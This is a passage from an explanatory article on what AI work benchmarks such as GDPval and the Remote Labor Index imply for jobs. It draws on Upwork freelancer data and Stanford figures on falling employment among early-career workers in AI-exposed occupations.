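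Tasks in a job also depend on one another. Suppose a model's work is good enough to build on 95% of the time, and a project has ten steps, each using the result of the last. If nobody checks along the way, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. This may be one reason why scores fell with task length on GDPval. Scores did not fall with length on the Remote Labor Index, so the pattern isn't universal, and a person who checks the work halfway through can catch errors before later steps build on them.

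Epoch AI expects that even near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would do less of the execution themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do. This seems the most reasonable reading of a high GDPval score, because the test largely leaves out planning, delegating and checking. Some workers could still lose their jobs, because if five people can hand most of the execution to a model, the firm may decide that it needs only three of them.

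### From jobs to the economy

A win rate also doesn't show when firms will act on it, since they still have to change their software, rules and habits. *GDPval* argues that a test of capability is useful because it can give an early warning, whereas figures on adoption and growth show a technology's effects only after it has spread, which took decades for electricity.

Labour-market data are the better guide to what has happened so far. Upwork is a useful source because the Remote Labor Index took most of its projects from there. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, that tracks 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' profiles, education, work history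 and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

Over that period, no model on the Index's leaderboard had passed more than about 4% of its projects. The two findings are compatible, because the categories most exposed to language models probably include writing, which the Index left out. Demand has shifted as well as shrunk. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

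Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes falling employment across the US economy among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers and less exposed occupations show no such fall, so total employment has changed little. The pattern remains after adjusting for interest rates and remote work, and when the technology industry is left out, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it.

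No one could have predicted from GDPval that beginners would be the ones affected, because it includes no beginners. A firm deciding whether to hire a graduate would want to know how the model's work compares with a graduate's.
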